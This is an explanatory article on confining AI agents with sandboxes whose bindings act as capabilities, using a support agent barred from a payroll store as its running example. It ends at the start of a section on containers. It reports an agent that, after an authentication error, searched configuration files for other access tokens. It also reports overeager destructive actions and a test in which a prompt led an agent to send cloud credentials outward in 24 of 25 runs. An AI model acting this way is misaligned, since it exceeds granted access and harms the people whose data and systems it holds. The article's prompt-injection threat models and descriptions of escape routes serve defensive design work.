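# Sandboxes with explicit data bindings as a permission system for AI agents

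## What does it mean to use a sandbox as an agent's permission system?

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it run code, call tools and act on the results. People use agents to repair software, answer customers and query databases. These tasks require access to resources that belong to someone, such as a folder, a mailbox or a table of records. A permission system determines which resources a particular agent can use.

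When a sandbox serves as an agent's permission system, the agent's code runs in an isolated environment without the access that other programs on the machine have. A trusted program outside the sandbox, the host, gives it a ready-to-use reference, or binding, to each data store the task needs. Without a binding or some other route to a store, the agent cannot reach it, so the bindings are the permissions. This leaves little to decide when the agent acts, whereas most permission systems for agents check rules at each attempted action, often with a person approving the doubtful cases. The idea of using bindings as permissions comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s.

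### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a host program describes tools to it, such as one that searches a database or one that sends an email. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, with a tool's name and arguments, the host runs that tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant as promising in which the model writes a short program that combines several tools, and the host runs the whole program in one step. This saves text, but it also means that the program can take many actions between one check and the next.

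The weak point in the loop is when results come back. The user's instructions, the contents of a web page and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and no hard boundary inside the model separates instructions from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in data that the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

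An agent can take a dangerous action even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons for dangerous actions: prompt injection, honest mistakes, overeagerness, and a model with goals of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, no attacker was involved. An agent trying to finish its task hit an authentication error and, instead of asking, searched configuration files for other access tokens.

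The newest models resist injection much better than might once have been expected. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in 0.09% of attempts on average; against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, they succeeded in 19.03%. However, the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, not against any of the models they reported on. The low figure therefore describes resistance to a fixed set of attacks, not to a person who studies the model in use and keeps trying. A success rate is also a poor basis for a rule that allows no exceptions, such as "this agent never reads the salary records".

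Odersky and colleagues therefore count the model among the system's untrusted parts and design for the worst case, in which it cooperates fully with an attacker. They accept that hostile text will sometimes sway the model, and they try to prevent it from then carrying out harmful actions.

### TICKETS and PAYROLL

Suppose a company runs a support agent that reads customers' complaints from a data store called TICKETS and drafts replies. The same database server holds another store, PAYROLL, which contains every employee's salary. The agent must be able to read TICKETS but not PAYROLL. Anyone who can file a complaint can write text that the agent will read, so the company has to assume that some ticket will eventually contain instructions to look up salaries.

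The simplest way to restrict an agent is to write "do not read PAYROLL" in its prompt. This is worth doing because it prevents some honest mistakes, but the agent still has a database login that opens both stores. The only thing protecting the salaries from a hostile ticket is the model's tendency to rank the prompt above the ticket, and the model is the component under attack.

A second arrangement puts a check outside the model. Before each action, a program compares the request with a list of rules and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. This is an improvement because a pattern match, unlike a model, can't be persuaded by hostile text. But the agent can still reach PAYROLL if the check fails to recognise an attempt. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas, shows how such rules fall short in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A rule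 that keeps the agent's file-reading tool away from a folder of keys doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same file. A rule against commands that begin with a deletion misses a script that deletes. A path inside the permitted folder can also lead to something outside it. For the support agent, a rule that blocks every query containing the word PAYROLL would miss a saved query that draws on the salary table under another name.

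In the third arrangement, the agent's code runs in a sandbox to which the host has given a reference to TICKETS but not to PAYROLL. Cloudflare, whose cloud platform is one of the main examples of this design, calls such a reference a binding. Even if the hostile ticket gets the model to write code that fetches the salaries, the code fails because PAYROLL is undefined in the sandbox, much as it would if the model had misspelt a variable. Blocking the attempt doesn't require a rule that anticipates it or a person to refuse it.

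This works only if the code has no other route to the data. If the sandbox can open network connections to the database server, and the code can read a configuration file containing the server's password, then withholding a reference to the database doesn't protect it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, makes a related point about limits on file and network access, each of which is much weaker without the other. A compromised agent could send sensitive files out if its network access were unrestricted, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access were unrestricted.

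Even a sandbox with no stray routes can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Code might escape through a flaw in the isolation software. It might misuse a connection that the host allowed, for instance by sending a request through an approved web service to an unintended destination. Or the agent might read TICKETS, as it should, and pass a customer's data to someone who should not have it. Leaving out the PAYROLL reference does not prevent this last failure, and neither does the rule-based arrangement. Odersky and colleagues observe that, under permission rules and confirmations, an agent can read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with each step permitted.

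### What it can touch, and when it must ask

*Permissions and sandboxing* distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must stop and ask. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each. One gives the agent read-only access, write access to the project folder, or full access, and the other determines when it pauses for a human decision. The settings are independent, so an agent can have narrow access and never ask, or broad access and ask all the time.

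Designers have often used the second question to make up for a loose answer to the first. By default, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes. Users who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in its August 2026 post. These rates alone don't prove much, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently can say no when a question seems worth reading.

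Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by a careless click, though they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing the prompts with its own product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% would be expected from approval fatigue, and general indifference to the test environment would not obviously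 produce it.

Users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

There are two solutions, and they address different questions. Anthropic's auto mode keeps the check at each action but gives the job to a second model, a classifier that blocks what looks destructive or outside the user's intent. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Shown the same commands as the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of them, so about 110 got past both the person and the classifier. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour from Anthropic's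 own staff, an earlier version let 17% through. These are good results for a reviewer, and much better than the human ones, but the classifier still misses some actions it should block.

The alternative is to draw the boundary so that most actions need no review. Claude Code runs commands inside its sandbox without asking, because the operating system confines them to certain folders and approved servers. It prompts the user only when a command tries to cross that boundary. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage. The company published no sample, period or method with that figure, and its own engineers are not typical users, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the effect is large.

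Claude Code still prompts the user when it tries to reach something outside its sandbox, and a tired user can approve the request carelessly. In the strict form of the TICKETS design, the support agent's sandbox has no such prompt. Somebody who wants the agent to have PAYROLL must go to the host and supply a reference, which is slower and more deliberate than answering a pop-up in the middle of other work.

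The price is upkeep. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing ["safe but high-maintenance"](placeholder)

<!-- Correction: I linked the preceding quoted words by mistake; they should be plain text. -->, since somebody has to configure each new tool, and the same post adds that anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A support agent with one store is easy to set up, but a general assistant is much harder because nobody can foresee its next task.

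### Where the idea comes from

The term "capability", as used here, dates from the 1960s and is unrelated to a model's skill. Designers of time-sharing computers, which many customers used at once, needed to keep one customer's computation out of another's memory. In an early design from MIT, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write to, or execute it. A program referred to a segment by its position in the list, so it could not refer to a segment that wasn't listed.

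The alternative is the access control list, a record kept with a resource of which users or programs may use it. A table shows how the two relate.

| | TICKETS | PAYROLL |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | nothing |
| Payroll clerk | nothing | read, write |
| Database administrator | read, write | read, write |

Each column is the access control list of one store, and each row lists the capabilities of one user. On this view, access control lists and capabilities contain the same information arranged differently, and many people in computer security took them to be equivalent.

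Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued that the table hides important differences between access control lists and capabilities. An access control list points from the resource to its users, so a program that wants the resource needs a separate way to name it. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it can both name the resource and permit its use. Access control lists also usually name accounts, because administrators can keep track of accounts, whereas capability systems distinguish individual running programs. Under an access control list, an agent started from the administrator's account therefore gets the administrator's permissions, whatever its task. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal model that the two kinds of system are fundamentally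 different.

Access that comes with the account is an example of ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens by itself for approved visitors. On an ordinary Unix system, a program asks to open a file by name and presents no credential. The system allows or refuses the request based on which user the program is running as.

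*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it BILL. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

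It is hard to say what the compiler should have done. It could have refused any file in the system directory, but some users might have had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, so someone would have had to keep a list and add each new one. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, and soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

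Hardy argued that the compiler acted for both the operators and the user and could not keep their authority separate. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate access that someone tricks it into using on behalf of a person who lacks that access. Hardy proposed passing capabilities instead of file names. The operators give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user gives it one for the debugging file. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler, and the name "BILL" alone does not give access to the file.

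The support agent with a general database login is in the compiler's position. Its authority comes from the company, but the name PAYROLL comes from whoever wrote the ticket. The software-security company Semgrep draws this parallel in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) and adds that the problem grows with every service an agent connects to, because text from any one of them can trigger the tools of all the others. Semgrep was promoting its own protocol proposal, but the point does not depend on it. In the sandbox with one reference, a ticket can still name PAYROLL, but naming it does not give the agent access.

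An agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler was ordinary code, so if it held two capabilities, it would use each for the purpose its programmer specified. A language model that holds two references can be talked into using the wrong one. Miller and colleagues note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. The same problem can occur within a single store. If the reference to TICKETS covers every customer, a ticket from one customer can name another customer's ticket number, and the agent has the authority to fetch that ticket. The remedy is again a narrower reference, one that covers only the tickets of the customer whose complaint the agent is answering.

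## How does a binding open one data store to an agent and leave the others out of reach?

Someone has to write the narrow reference that lets the support agent read one customer's tickets and nothing else. Cloudflare's platform is a good example of how to do this, because the company has published the full interface and its engineers' reasons for the design. Cloudflare calls a program on its platform a Worker. Since September 2025, a running Worker has been able to start another Worker from code that did not exist when developers deployed the first one. The new Worker, called a Dynamic Worker, is the sandbox, and the Worker that starts it is the host.

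### One ticket, step by step

Suppose the support agent needs to look at ticket 4711 before drafting a reply. The host first describes to the model what its code can call, which here is a single object, TICKETS, with one method, `read`. The model answers with a short program:

```js
// Written by the model
import { WorkerEntrypoint } from "cloudflare:workers";

export default class extends WorkerEntrypoint {
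  async run() {
    return await this.env.TICKETS.read("4711");
  }
}
```

So far this is only text. The parts of the host that run it look roughly like this, adapted from the examples in Cloudflare's *Bindings*:

```js
// Written by the company
import { WorkerEntrypoint } from "cloudflare:workers";

export class Tickets extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async read(ticketId) {
    return await this.env.COMPANY_DB
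      .prepare("SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?")
      .bind(ticketId, this.ctx.props.customer)
      .first();
  }
}

// Inside the host's request handler
const sandbox = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-01",
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": agentCode },
  env: { TICKETS: ctx.exports.Tickets({ props: { customer: "82" } }) },
  globalOutbound: null,
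});
const result = await sandbox.getEntrypoint().run();
```

`LOADER` is itself a binding. Most bindings point at a resource, but this one gives access to the interface for starting sandboxes, as Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* explains, so a Worker without it can't start any. Calling `load` creates a new isolate, a lightweight separate instance of the JavaScript engine V8, and puts the model's program in it. Varda, Pai and Gupta report in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. The host can therefore make a new one for every program and throw it away afterwards.

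Two of the settings determine what the program can access. The environment object, `env`, contains only what the host passes in, which here is TICKETS. Setting `globalOutbound` to `null` cuts the program off from the network. JavaScript's general functions for opening connections, `fetch` and `connect`, still exist inside the isolate but throw an error when called.

The host keeps the `Tickets` class outside the sandbox and puts a stub inside, an object that forwards each call to the real one. When the model's program calls `read("4711")`, the stub sends the method's name and argument to the host, where the method runs with the host's access. The method uses `COMPANY_DB`, the host's own binding to a database that holds salaries as well as tickets. It also adds to the query the customer number from `props`, a set of properties that the host fixed when it made the stub and that the sandbox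 cannot read. If ticket 4711 belongs to customer 82, the database returns the row and the host passes it to the program. If malicious text in a ticket had led the model to request another customer's ticket, the query would have found nothing.

Suppose the hostile ticket contains a request for salaries. The obvious program to read them calls `this.env.PAYROLL.read(...)`, which fails inside the isolate because the environment object has no `PAYROLL` entry. JavaScript can't call a method on an undefined value, so no message reaches the host.

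The program could also invent a method and call `this.env.TICKETS.readPayroll()`. The stub would forward this call to the real object because it has no list of that object's methods. Kenton Varda explains in *We've added JavaScript-native RPC to Cloudflare Workers* that a stub appears to have a method of every possible name, and a call fails with an error if the real object has no such method. The program can't read `COMPANY_DB` through the stub either, because outside code can use only what the class defines, and the database binding belongs to the individual instance.

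Every ordinary method on the class is part of the agent's permission, even if the description given to the model omits it. If a colleague adds a `deleteAll` method to `Tickets` for a clean-up job and leaves it out of the description, the agent's code can still call it by guessing the name.

### Why the agent cannot make its own stub

Access through a stub doesn't depend on a secret string, so the sandbox contains no password that the model could guess or copy to open PAYROLL. Cloudflare says stubs "have no global identifier and cannot be forged".

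Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) describes an open-source system for remote procedure calls, in which a program calls a method on an object in another program. Each side of a connection keeps a numbered table of the objects it has exposed to the other side, and a message that calls a method identifies the object by its number. Code that could write its own messages might put in any number, but the host looks that number up only in its table for that connection. If the host has exposed only TICKETS, no number leads to PAYROLL. The system also never reuses a number during a connection, so an old reference can't come to point at a new object. The early MIT design, with its list of capabilities for each computation, worked on the same principle.

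Cap'n Web is for browsers and web servers, and the call system inside Workers is older and uses a different message format. But *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) describes the two as having the same semantics, which the argument here depends on.

The hidden properties hold values that the agent's code can't read or change. Cloudflare's main example is a chat agent that should post only to its assigned room. The host writes one class with one method, `post`, and makes a different stub for each agent. Each stub's properties hold the room's name, the chat service's key and the name shown on the agent's messages. The agent's code supplies only the message text. It can't switch rooms, and it can't print the key because no variable in its isolate contains it.

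This protects a value only if the host keeps it in the properties. For long-running jobs, Cloudflare also lets the host attach metadata recording which customer each job belongs to. This metadata resembles a stub's properties, but the sandboxed code can read it, and Cloudflare warns developers not to put keys or tokens in it. A badly written method can also expose the value, for example by returning the chat service's full error message with the key still in it.

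Hiding the key only prevents its theft. Code that can't see the key can still call the method that uses it, as often as the host allows. An attacker who controls the chat agent's program can't copy the key to use later, but can flood the room with messages while in control of the program.

### Writing code instead of calling tools

Most agents request tools one call at a time instead of writing programs. Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to describe its tools to any agent. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai proposed keeping MCP but changing what the model is shown.

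In Code Mode, the host converts the tool descriptions into interfaces in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. For the support agent, the interface might be:

```ts
interface Tickets {
  // Returns the numbers of the customer's open tickets.
  listOpen(): Promise<string[]>;
  // Returns the text of one ticket.
  read(ticketId: string): Promise<string>;
}
```

The model reads this and gets a single tool, which runs code. To find open tickets that mention a refund, it writes a program that lists the tickets, reads each one and keeps those containing the word. The program runs in a Dynamic Worker with no network access. Each tool call goes to the host, which holds the access tokens, adds the right one and passes the request to the real tool. The model sees only what the program returns, whereas with separate tool calls it would have had to read every ticket in full.

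Varda and Pai's main argument for this approach is that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls, because they have seen a great deal of real code in training and few tool calls, most of them contrived. They report that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, this way, though the post gives no measurements. Varda and colleagues later reported that turning one set of tools into a TypeScript interface cut the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 81%. The saving is plausible, since the intermediate results no longer pass through the model, but the figure is the company's own and doesn't bear on security.

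If the program reads a ticket and discards it, the ticket never reaches the model, so any instructions hidden in it can't influence the model. But a person who approves "run this code" may be approving a thousand reads at once. Cloudflare's ready-made component for running such code puts each program in a new sandbox and stops it after 30 seconds by default, and the host can also cap processor time and the number of outgoing requests. These limits reduce the damage a runaway program can do, but they don't distinguish tickets the agent should read from ones it shouldn't, so the code for `read` has to make that check.

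The interface can't restrict access either, because the sandbox doesn't enforce it. Cloudflare points out that TypeScript doesn't check types at runtime, so hostile code can send a list or an object where the interface specifies a string. The interface only describes how to call the method, so the method has to handle calls that don't follow that description.

### From live objects to capabilities

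Bindings existed before the agents that now use them. In an earlier post on Cloudflare's blog, Varda explained why a Worker's environment contains live objects where other platforms use strings. A typical program reads a database's address and secret key from its settings, then connects. If a developer prints those settings to a log while debugging, everyone who can read the log has access to the key. A Worker that uses KV, Cloudflare's key-value store, instead gets an object that is already connected. The object contains the store's encryption key, but neither the Worker nor the account owner can see that key.

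Varda also complained that access control lists require an administrator to connect a server to a resource in two steps, first pointing the server at the resource and then telling the resource to accept the server. He said people forget the second step until it causes an outage, or get tired of it and give everything access to everything. With a binding, pointing the Worker at the store also grants access, and a Worker with no binding starts with no access.

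Varda gave a modern example of the confused deputy problem. A social media site lets users supply the web address of a picture, and its server fetches the picture. One user supplies the address of an internal service instead. The server can reach that service and the user can't, so the server fetches the private page and displays it as the user's picture. If internal services are reachable only through bindings, the server can't reach them through any address a user supplies. Varda conceded an exception that dated from the platform's original design in 2017. A Worker placed in front of a company's own web server could still reach that server through ordinary requests.

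A binding already both named a resource and gave permission to use it. But Varda admitted that bindings were "not a complete capability system", because one Worker couldn't pass a binding to another. Sandboxes for agents depend on that ability. If a program can't pass on a reference, only the person who deploys a Worker can decide what it may use, and they have to decide in advance. A host couldn't, for example, look at an incoming complaint and give the agent access to that customer's tickets.

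Cloudflare removed the obstacle in stages. The remote-call system that Varda presented in April 2024 let Workers pass objects and functions to each other, with the recipient getting a stub. In his example, a login service checks a visitor's cookie and, if it is valid, returns an object with methods for reading that user's profile and sending them a notification. The service offers no other way to get such an object, so later calls don't have to present the cookie. But developers still had to declare the initial connection between two Workers at deployment, and a Worker couldn't create new connections while it ran.

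That changed in September 2025, when Cloudflare's *Automatic loopback bindings via ctx.exports* (2025) announced that each Worker would have ready-made bindings to its own exported classes. On the same day, Varda announced the interface for loading sandboxes, which accepts those bindings in `env`. A host could now make a stub for customer 82 and pass it to a program the model had just written. Varda told a mailing list of capability enthusiasts that the sandbox used "a capability-based permissions model", with the parent Worker acting as supervisor. In *capnweb*, a thread Nagra (2025) started on the same list, Varda traced the capnweb protocol back through his own Cap'n Proto to CapTP, an older protocol for passing capabilities between machines.

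The environment of a Dynamic Worker can hold plain data and stubs for classes, but the host can't directly pass on its own binding to a KV store or a database. The developer has to wrap that binding in a class like `Tickets`. So the company's code, not Cloudflare's, separates the tickets from the salaries in a shared database.

### Four conditions

The statement "PAYROLL is unreachable" is therefore a conclusion, and it holds only if four things are true:

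1. The agent's code cannot break out of its isolate.
2. Every route out of the sandbox is a binding.
3. Each binding's own code enforces its limit.
4. The host handed over the right bindings.

Cloudflare is mostly responsible for containing the code. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security flaws are more common in V8 than in the software that separates virtual machines, and they list further layers of protection Cloudflare has added for this reason.

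The developer has to close the other routes, because network access is open by default. If the host omits `globalOutbound`, the sandbox inherits the host's network access, which according to Cloudflare usually means the whole public internet. The agent still reads its tickets without error, so the omission may go unnoticed until somebody uses the open connection. Cloudflare's examples for serving static files and for running long jobs omit the setting. Those examples are for running customers' applications, which may well need the internet, but a developer who copied one of them for the support agent would get a sandbox with an open connection as well as the binding to TICKETS.

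The host can also set `globalOutbound` to one of its own classes, which then receives every request from the sandbox and can inspect, change or refuse it. Cloudflare suggests this for code that relies on existing web libraries, but says the most secure design is to block the network and supply bindings. The class is in effect another binding, and a broad one, so its code has to enforce a limit, as the code behind any binding must.

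A host can hand over the wrong bindings without any error in the sandbox. In the example above, the host wrote customer number 82 into the stub. If it had taken that number from the text of the complaint, whoever wrote the complaint would have chosen whose tickets the agent could read. Cloudflare's example for long jobs takes the customer's identifier from a header of the incoming request. This keeps the example short, but anyone who can send a request can put any value in that header, so a real host must first establish who the sender is.

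A subtler mistake is to reuse a sandbox that holds another customer's binding. Besides `load`, Cloudflare offers `get`, which stores a sandbox under an identifier and may reuse it when the host asks for that identifier again. Cloudflare tells developers that an identifier must always stand for the same content, including the environment object. Suppose a developer names the sandbox "support-v3", after the version of the code, and a request for customer 82 starts it with a TICKETS stub fixed to that customer. If a request for customer 90 asks for "support-v3" a minute later, Cloudflare may supply the same running sandbox, with customer 82's stub still in it. The agent would then answer customer 90 with access to customer 82's tickets. To prevent this, the developer can use `load` or, as Cloudflare recommends, compute the identifier from the code and the configuration together. That computation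 must include the customer number.

### Two customers, one key

That leaves the condition that each binding's code enforces its limit. Cloudflare's documentation contains a wrapper that is short enough to check by hand. It lets many customers share one KV store, in which each value is filed under a text key, and it is meant to confine each customer's sandbox to that customer's own values. The host gives the stub a hidden prefix made of the word "customer", a hyphen and the customer's identifier. When the sandbox asks for a key, the wrapper looks up the prefix, a colon and the requested key:

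```ts
async get(key: string): Promise<string | null> {
  return this.env.MY_KV.get(`${this.ctx.props.prefix}:${key}`);
}
```

The code in the sandbox can't see or change the prefix, and it has no other method for reading the store. It seems to follow that customer 1 can't read anything that belongs to someone else. Whether it does follow depends on something Cloudflare doesn't discuss, namely which characters a customer identifier may contain. If it may contain a colon, the wrapper fails:

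| Customer identifier | Key the sandbox asks for | Key the wrapper looks up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:x | customer-1:2:x |
| 1:2 | x | customer-1:2:x |

Both requests reach the same entry, so customer "1" can read the value that customer "1:2" stored under "x". Customer "1" can also overwrite it, because the wrapper's `put` method builds keys the same way. Customer "1" can reach all the entries of customer "1:2" by putting "2:" in front of each key, but customer "1:2" can reach only those entries of customer "1" whose keys begin with "2:".

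This problem arises only if customer identifiers can contain colons. If the company numbers its customers, or gives them random identifiers made of letters, digits and hyphens, the wrapper is sound. In any stored key, the text between "customer-" and the first colon is then the customer's identifier, and everything after that colon is the key the sandbox asked for, even if it contains more colons. Each entry therefore belongs to exactly one customer. If identifiers can contain colons, the first colon may not mark the end of the identifier. A service that lets people choose their own account names could have this problem without anyone noticing. An attacker who saw an account called "1:2" could register the name "1" and reach that account's entries by asking for keys that start with "2:".

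The simplest repair is to refuse identifiers that contain a colon. If the company can't control its identifiers, the host can encode them when it makes the stub:

```ts
props: { prefix: `customer-${encodeURIComponent(customerId)}` }
```

This standard JavaScript function replaces a colon with "%3A" and a percent sign with "%25", so an encoded identifier never contains a colon and two different identifiers never give the same result. Customer "1:2" now looks up "customer-1%3A2:x". Customer "1" can't produce that key, because every key the wrapper builds for that customer starts with "customer-1:".

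A more thorough fix is to stop sharing the store. Cloudflare's Durable Object Facets feature gives dynamically loaded code its own small database, and neither that code nor the host's supervising object can open the other's database. If each customer has a separate database, even a cleverly chosen key can only reach that customer's data. The host must still pick the right database for each customer, so a wrong identifier can still do harm, but the agent's code no longer supplies any part of the name the host looks up.

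This is the misuse of an allowed connection, one of the three failures distinguished in the TICKETS example. The isolate holds, the stub is genuine and the prefix stays secret, but one customer still reads another's data because only a punctuation convention separated them. `Tickets` would have a worse version of this flaw if its code pasted the ticket number into the text of the database query. The question marks in the query make the database treat whatever the sandbox sends as a value to compare. Without them, the sandbox could send query language instead of a number, and it would run with the host's binding to a database that also holds PAYROLL.

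### Where authorization still happens

Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns, "Code execution does not replace authorization", and tells developers to enforce permissions and any necessary approvals in the host's code before an action takes effect. This seems to contradict the idea that the sandbox is the agent's permission system. If the host still has to check permissions, it isn't obvious what the bindings have replaced.

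Bindings replace the checks on everything the host did not hand over, so PAYROLL needs no rule of its own. For the stores the host did hand over, permission depends on ordinary authorization code in the methods. In `Tickets`, that code is the clause that compares the customer number. In another example from Cloudflare, the binding determines which document the code can use. Its hidden properties contain the document's identifier and a list of permissions, "read" and "write", which the class has to enforce.

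Such a rule is usually easier to get right than a filter on commands or network traffic. Whoever writes `read` has to consider one argument with one meaning. Varda and colleagues point out that to filter web requests, the host must work out the full meaning of each one, including all its headers and parameters, before it can tell whether to allow it. They find it simpler to write a wrapper that contains only the permitted functions. Simpler code can still be wrong, as the colon in the customer identifier shows, but a reviewer can read all of a wrapper that is only a few lines long.

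The broader a binding is, the more work remains for authorization, and Cloudflare supports some very broad ones. For services with thousands of operations, it recommends providing two tools. One searches the service's documentation, and the other runs code that can call any operation in the service through a single function, `request`. Cloudflare uses this pattern to give agents access to its own entire programming interface. The sandbox around that code is as strict as the one around the support agent: it has no network connection, it holds one reference, and the key stays with the host. But through that reference, the code can do everything the key allows. If the company offered its database to the support agent through a function like that, PAYROLL would be out of reach only if the code behind `request` recognised and refused every call that touched it.

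## Which other kinds of sandbox enforce the same rule, and how strong is each?

A Dynamic Worker suits a short program that reads a few tickets and returns an answer, but an agent that has to run a company's test suite or compile its software needs files, processes and installed programs. Operating systems, containers, virtual machines, WebAssembly and databases can each give an agent TICKETS and withhold PAYROLL. They differ in how much they leave open by default and in what an attacker would have to break.

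### Folders on the user's own machine

Claude Code and Codex often work on a developer's own computer, where the operating system can confine the commands they run. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which starts a program with a restricted view of the machine's files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines it with seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. A program has to go through the kernel to open any file or connection. The limits therefore also apply to every program that a command starts, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains.

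Bubblewrap and Seatbelt both stop a command from reading a forbidden folder, but Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* shows that they do it differently. On Linux, Bubblewrap builds a new file system for the command and attaches only the listed folders, so a request for anything else returns "No such file or directory". Under Seatbelt, the folder is still there, but the kernel refuses the request with "Operation not permitted". Bubblewrap is closer to a missing binding, because an unlisted folder doesn't exist in the command's file system.

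Neither product comes set up that strictly. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, it restricts only writing and network access, so commands can read files freely. Codex also limits writes to the project folder and turns the network off, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes an optional profile that makes chosen paths unreadable. Zed is a code editor with its own agent, and its *Sandboxing* documentation says that sandboxed commands can read most of the file system.

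This is probably because compilers and test tools read libraries and settings from all over a disk. But if PAYROLL were a folder on the same machine, an agent in such a sandbox could read it. The agent couldn't send the salaries out directly, because the network is off, but they would be in the text the model reads and could appear in a reply.

An administrator can reverse Claude Code's default with settings like these:

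```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/support/tickets"]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/support/payroll/**)"]
  }
}
```

The first block hides the user's home folder from commands and then reopens the ticket folder, which works because an `allowRead` entry overrides a `denyRead` entry, according to the University of Vermont's guide. The second block is necessary because the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead, and Anthropic warns that a `denyRead` entry doesn't stop the file-reading tool. Commands can't reach the payroll folder because nobody granted access to it, but the second block has to name the folder to keep the file-reading tool out.

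Apache Magpie's setup also clears the environment variables before Claude Code starts. A program inherits these variables from the shell that launches it, and developers often keep access keys in them. If they weren't cleared, the agent's commands could use those keys without opening a file, which is a simple case of ambient authority.

Folder permissions have another weakness that bindings avoid. The file that a path leads to can change. An agent that can write to a folder can put a link there that leads somewhere else. Anthropic advises following all links before checking whether the result lies inside the permitted folder. On Linux, Zed opens the approved path once and keeps the kernel's reference to the object it found. That reference is in effect a capability, since it stays attached to the same object even if someone changes the path. Zed can't guarantee this for files on a Windows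 drive that a Linux subsystem opens, and it warns users about this, although its own tests found no way to exploit it.

### Why file limits need network limits

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, but it also asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction.

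Either a file limit or a network limit would have stopped this theft. But with only a file limit, the agent could still have sent out everything in the project folder, which it has to read to do its work. With only a network limit, it could have copied the credentials into the project, and the employee might later have published them.

The limits on files and network connections also depend on each other technically. Claude Code's sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. On Linux, they connect to the proxy through a Unix socket, which links programs on one machine and appears in the file system as a file, so a rule about files can also restrict connections. Other sockets lead to more powerful programs, such as the service that starts containers, and a command that could open one of those might use the program to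 act outside the sandbox. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening these sockets.

Products handle incomplete network settings differently. In Codex, if a user turns on network access but not the filtering proxy, commands can connect anywhere. If the user turns on both but lists no destinations, commands can't connect to anything. In Snowflake's coding agent, an empty list means "allow all", according to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*. An administrator who moved from Codex to Snowflake's agent and kept an empty list would open the network without noticing.

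### Containers and virtual machines

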